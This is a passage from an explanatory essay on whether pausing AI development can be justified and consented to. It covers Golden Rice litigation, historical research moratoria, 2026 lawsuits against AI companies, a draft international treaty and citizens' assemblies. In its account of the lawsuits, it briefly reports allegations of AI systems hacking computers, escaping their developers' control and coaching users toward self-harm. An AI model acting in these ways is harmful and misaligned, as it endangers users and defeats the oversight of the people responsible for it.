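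Other GM crops have gone ahead. In April 2026 regulators approved a different rice, with extra iron and zinc, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). ISAAA promotes agricultural biotechnology and had organised seminars on it for Philippine judges. MASIPAG wants that rice suspended as well. According to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), it argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, which a new seed will not fix.

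Permission alone might not lead many people to eat Golden Rice. In a survey of 333 Filipino adults, reliable information and confidence that shops would stock the rice were the strongest influences on whether people intended to eat it (ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026)). The same problem could arise with medicines designed by AI.

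The comparison with AI fails mainly because people can avoid Golden Rice but cannot opt out of an AI catastrophe. Shoppers can recognise the rice by its yellow colour. Farmers have less choice, since pollen and mixed seed can carry the modified genes into a neighbour's field, and organic farmers in the Philippines are not allowed to grow GM crops. The worst plausible harm from the rice is also tiny compared with an AI catastrophe. Anyone who accepts the court's reasoning about rice has to accept a pause in AI, but a person can support a pause even if they find that reasoning absurd.

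### Who answered for the harm

American law offers some support for the complaint that regulators aren't held accountable for delay. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family sue the government over an oral polio vaccine that had given their baby polio, because they alleged that officials had approved it in breach of binding rules. In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007), a federal appeals court held that terminally ill patients had no constitutional right to experimental drugs that had passed only the first phase of testing. The cases raised different legal questions, but patients harmed by a careless approval had a better chance in court than patients denied a drug still being tested.

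The Philippine judges likewise blamed officials for monitoring too little, not for letting children go without vitamin A. The AIDS activists did make regulators answer for withheld benefits, but through protest. They could organise because they knew they were ill and which drugs they wanted. Most people who would die because of an AI pause don't yet know that they will need a cure, and nobody can tell them what it would be.

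People who impose risks often escape accountability too. Nobody had to answer for the risk that the 1945 Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere, and many of those exposed to its fallout died before Congress offered compensation. This undermines the idea that society always punishes reckless action and forgives excessive caution.

### Whether the halts ended

The halts in American recombinant DNA research ended within months. In the Philippines, the Supreme Court stopped field trials of GM eggplant in December 2015 and set that decision aside in July 2016, partly because the trials had already finished. The halt on Golden Rice had lasted more than a year and a half by December 2025. Drug approval, by contrast, is a permanent system that each new medicine has to pass through.

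In 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza and related threats more dangerous. It lifted the pause three years later, after adopting a review process. In 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops. Their parliament has extended it repeatedly, so a measure that began with a fair vote and an end date has lasted more than 20 years.

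The halts that ended soonest gave particular people a definite task. The biologists had a conference to prepare for, and the Cambridge panel had a report to write. The Golden Rice developers, by contrast, have to satisfy judges that a crop is safe without knowing how much evidence will be enough. This suggests the conditions for lifting an AI pause matter more than whether its supporters call it temporary. But the research that resumed quickly was also cheaper and less controversial, which may explain much of the difference.

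### How the choice of cases shapes the lesson

Different examples could have supported almost any conclusion. Caution looks wise in the case of thalidomide, but deadly when we consider the drugs that reached heart patients late. Trinity makes physicists look careful, but in the 1954 Castle Bravo test, an American hydrogen bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as scientists had predicted because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, none of whom had agreed to the test.

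Hindsight also makes the examples misleading. Critics of the FDA count the good drugs it delayed, while the useless drugs it kept off the market get little attention. Asilomar is famous partly because recombinant DNA turned out to be safe and useful. Few people would remember the biologists if the research had led nowhere, and if it had caused an epidemic, people would remember them for resuming it too soon.

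Survivorship bias is total for extinction, because everyone who looks back at past gambles lives in a world where humanity survived them. The record would contain no human extinction whether those gambles were safe or lucky. The case that the Trinity test could not have ignited the atmosphere therefore rests on the physicists' calculations, which are good evidence, and not on humanity's survival.

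## Law and policy: current complaints against AI risk and against slowing AI

The parents in the polio vaccine case sued after their baby fell ill. But two California lawsuits from 2026 mostly concern future harms. In one, nonprofit groups want a judge to stop AI companies from building more advanced models. In the other, customers object to the companies' plans to slow down.

### The suit to stop development

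On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The four nonprofits asked the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the executives' own warnings, including Amodei's 25% estimate.

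Nonprofits have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, building AGI or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also call these practices a public nuisance, which roughly means an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as public health.

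Private parties can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if the practice has cost them money or property, and exposure to a risk of extinction doesn't count. The nonprofits therefore claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer on similar grounds, so this claim may be enough to give them standing. But the injury they allege is a strain on four organisations' budgets, while their real complaint is that the companies could kill everyone.

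The day after the filing, no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled.

### The suit against slowing down

The other case began on 18 September in a federal court in California. Four plaintiffs who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini want to represent every paying subscriber in the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the companies behind these products made an illegal agreement on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. The alleged injury is that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable.

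If the subscribers win, federal antitrust law entitles them to three times their losses, and a judge could order the companies to stop coordinating. They first have to prove that the companies had an agreement. Rivals may lawfully make similar choices, and even praise each other's ideas, if each decides for itself. A few approving posts on social media are weak evidence of an agreement. The day after the filing, the companies had not commented, and a judge still had to decide whether the four subscribers could represent the others.

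If the companies did agree, the agreement might be illegal even if their intentions were good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a rule against competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because it thought only Congress could make an exception to antitrust law for that reason. Competitors are, however, free to ask Congress for a law together. The subscribers say they wouldn't object if the companies asked for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

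### What each side treats as the wrong

A judge could agree both with the nonprofits, who deny that companies may decide by themselves to build dangerous systems, and with the subscribers, who deny that companies may agree among themselves how fast to develop AI. Congress could then slow AI development by law without contradicting either ruling. Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, is himself afraid that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

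Neither case depends on whether the public consented. An agreement to slow down would be just as illegal if nine-tenths of subscribers had asked for it. If one company slowed down alone, its customers would lose as much but would have no antitrust claim, because there would be no agreement. Something like this happened after Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

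The judge in the nonprofits' case will have to decide whether the companies' practices are unlawful or unfair, and whether those practices caused the nonprofits any loss. A public vote in favour of superintelligence might influence the decision, but the nonprofits don't have to prove that no such vote took place.

The people with the strongest complaints have no part in either suit. A patient who dies waiting for a cure may never have subscribed to a chatbot, and someone in Nigeria who is exposed to AI risk can't join a class of American subscribers.

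State governments have a better claim to speak for the public, though so far only for their own residents. In October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. They also want a court to bar the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Either that order or the one the nonprofits want would rest on laws that legislators wrote without superintelligence in mind, so those laws would provide only weak collective consent to a measure that could delay medicine worldwide.

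### Who would impose a slowdown

Current proposals differ a good deal in who would decide. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people have signed, calls for a prohibition that would require "strong public buy-in" to lift but not to impose.

Someone who thinks developers should have asked first will find this natural. But if the public stayed evenly divided, the prohibition would continue indefinitely, even though half the population wanted it to end and nobody had voted for it. Regular renewal votes would avoid this.

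*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how such a prohibition might work. The agreement would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, which is less than developers used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Anyone who wanted to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility, and some AI research would become illegal. The halt could last for decades, though people could keep using existing AI.

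An executive council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and other powerful states might join later. The draft keeps the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. This is sensible if AI develops in unexpected ways, but it gives two governments, only one of which has to win competitive elections, control over when everyone else may have the technology.

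Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. His November plan would have legislators require risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside each AI company, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic has begun to follow some of these rules voluntarily.

Under this plan, elected politicians would have more control over how companies build superintelligence, but the companies could still decide to build it. That would give voters who wanted careful development much of what they asked for, but it would still expose those who wanted no superintelligence to whatever risk remained.

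On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the companies would agree on the limits and have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Such an agreement among competitors is close to what the subscribers are suing over, so it would be much safer legally if a government ordered it.

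The title also promises control, which is different from consent. People could remain in control of a superintelligence that a company had built without asking them. That would be far better than losing control, but they would still have faced the risk of losing it.

Any of these measures would need more political support than it has now. Democrats will take over both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders want AI legislation, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. But President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown and could veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house. Amodei's plan has met with little enthusiasm outside his company, writes Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

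### Laws and business decisions

Suppose Congress enacted a two-year pause. Researchers and patients who opposed it could not veto it, but they would have had a vote in electing that Congress and could campaign for repeal.

Outsiders have nothing comparable when a company decides to build superintelligence. The company's directors answer to its owners, and owning computers does not give anyone the right to endanger other people with them.

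Developers might answer that they understand AI much better than legislators do. That makes them good advisers, but it doesn't entitle them to impose AI risk on people without consent, just as knowing more about runways than villagers do doesn't entitle aviation engineers to build one through the village.

Developers also have too much to gain to be neutral judges. Karpf pointed out that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slows every company can benefit the one in the lead. Amodei may have been sincere, but this is a reason to doubt companies' authority to decide how fast AI should be developed, as well as their authority to release it.

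A legislature's authority has limits too. It can pass a foolish pause that people may still have to obey. Lobbyists may have written parts of the law, or voters may have chosen their representatives because of taxes, without thinking about AI. Majorities also can't do whatever they like to a minority. A legislature that blocked a safe cancer drug to protect its makers' competitors would wrong the patients even if the vote was fair. If a legislature approves a pause, patients can no longer complain that it was imposed without asking anyone, but they can still complain that the delay harms them too much.

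### Whether permission to build is enough

Developers can reply that building advanced AI is legal. If a legislature's decision to forbid it carries authority, so should its decision to allow it.

This would be a strong argument if legislators had made such a decision. Congress did make one about nuclear power. It required each plant to get a license from a regulator and let local residents demand a hearing. In 1957 it also limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident and arranged compensation for victims. People living near two planned plants challenged the limit, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1978. The residents still faced a risk they hadn't chosen, but their representatives had considered it and made rules for it.

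Congress has done nothing similar for superintelligence. The nearest thing to official approval is an accord that Trump and six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies promised internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight, but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no binding rules.

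Trump's election is some evidence that Americans permit rapid AI development, which he has openly favoured, and a defender of the companies could say that this is how representative government works. But a president can't make law by signing a voluntary accord with companies, and most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished liberties from powers. A person has a liberty to do something if no duty forbids it, and a power if they can change what other people are required to do. Because the law is silent, AI companies have a liberty to build. That liberty doesn't oblige anyone to put up with the danger, so the nonprofits can ask a court to stop the companies. A legislature that enacts a pause uses a power, and everyone under its laws then has a duty to comply.

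California law also treats silence and approval differently. Under the state's Civil Code, nothing that a statute expressly authorises can count as a nuisance. The nonprofits' nuisance claim would probably fail if the legislature had clearly authorised the training of superintelligence, but it hasn't, so the companies can't use this defence.

A government may well share responsibility for a danger it chose not to forbid, as Sunstein and Vermeule would insist, but its failure to act doesn't mean the public agreed to the danger. If Congress debated superintelligence and voted to license it, developers would have a much better answer to the complaint about consent, roughly as good as the one a government could give for a pause.

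### People in other countries

That answer would work only for Americans, but a licence or a pause would affect people in India about as much as people in Ohio.

International law gives foreigners a stronger complaint against the licence than against the pause. The *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, concerned fumes from a Canadian smelter that had damaged land in Washington State. The tribunal held that no country may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country. Lawyers have since extended the principle to other cross-border harms. No similar principle obliges a country to let its companies invent medicines for foreigners.

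A country that pauses only its own companies needs little authority over anyone else. If the United States did this, a patient in Lagos could call the pause selfish or mistaken, but the United States wouldn't be telling her what to do.

Such a pause might not last long, though. According to the draft agreement's estimates, if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A longer halt therefore has to bind countries that might want to continue. The draft proposes offering them security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing economic sanctions if necessary. According to the draft, a determined coalition would probably also be able to suppress projects elsewhere.

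The shortest pauses are the easiest to authorise. A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, and a government that signs because it couldn't withstand sanctions has consented only weakly. The United States and China together have only about a fifth of the world's people. If superintelligence carried a high risk of killing everyone, the two countries could justify forcing others to stop as self-defence, which doesn't require the other side's consent. If the risk were one in a thousand, they would find it much harder to explain to India why it may not build its own system.

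### A global citizens' assembly

Landemore (2023), a political theorist at Yale, argued that new government agencies would not be enough and that the world's citizens should help govern AI. She favours citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people chosen by lottery hear from experts and debate before making recommendations.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore proposed a three-stage consultation. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. This could produce draft principles within months. Groups would then discuss the draft online. Finally, if there was time, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, which could approve, amend or replace the earlier results. The United Nations would convene it.

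Parts of this already exist. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users across 159 countries in one week, and Meta held online discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries.

The fast first stage is the weakest as a form of consent. The companies that need the public's permission would run the consultation, and their models would summarise the answers. Landemore acknowledges this and cites an *Economist* investigation that found AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. Consulting people through chatbots would also miss those who don't use them. These people have one of the best complaints about AI risk, since they bear it without using the product.

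A month later, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed another role for an assembly. Companies and governments might slow down if they were sure their rivals were doing the same. Inspectors who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own standards can't give rivals that assurance. Landemore and Tang think an assembly independent of companies and governments could serve as a witness that all sides trust.

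Members of the public can decide how much danger is worth accepting, but they may be less suited to monitoring companies and handling emergencies. They would have to rely on specialists to tell them whether a company had secretly trained a larger model, and they couldn't meet quickly enough to respond to an emergency.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), to giving such assemblies the final decision, because everyone else would have to defer to a few people they didn't choose and can't remove. Ireland avoided this problem by putting questions to a referendum after assemblies had discussed them. Nobody can hold a binding global referendum, and Landemore expects the result to be no more enforceable than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments could ignore it, though they would find it harder to claim they knew what the world wanted.

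An assembly would still represent people whom the other proposals leave out. If it had 1,000 members and matched the world's population, about 180 would come from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. The organisers could ask members to set the highest risk of catastrophe at which a company may launch and the longest delay worth accepting to reduce that risk. At current death rates, at least 70 members would die within ten years, so some of the people with most to lose from a long pause would have a vote on it.
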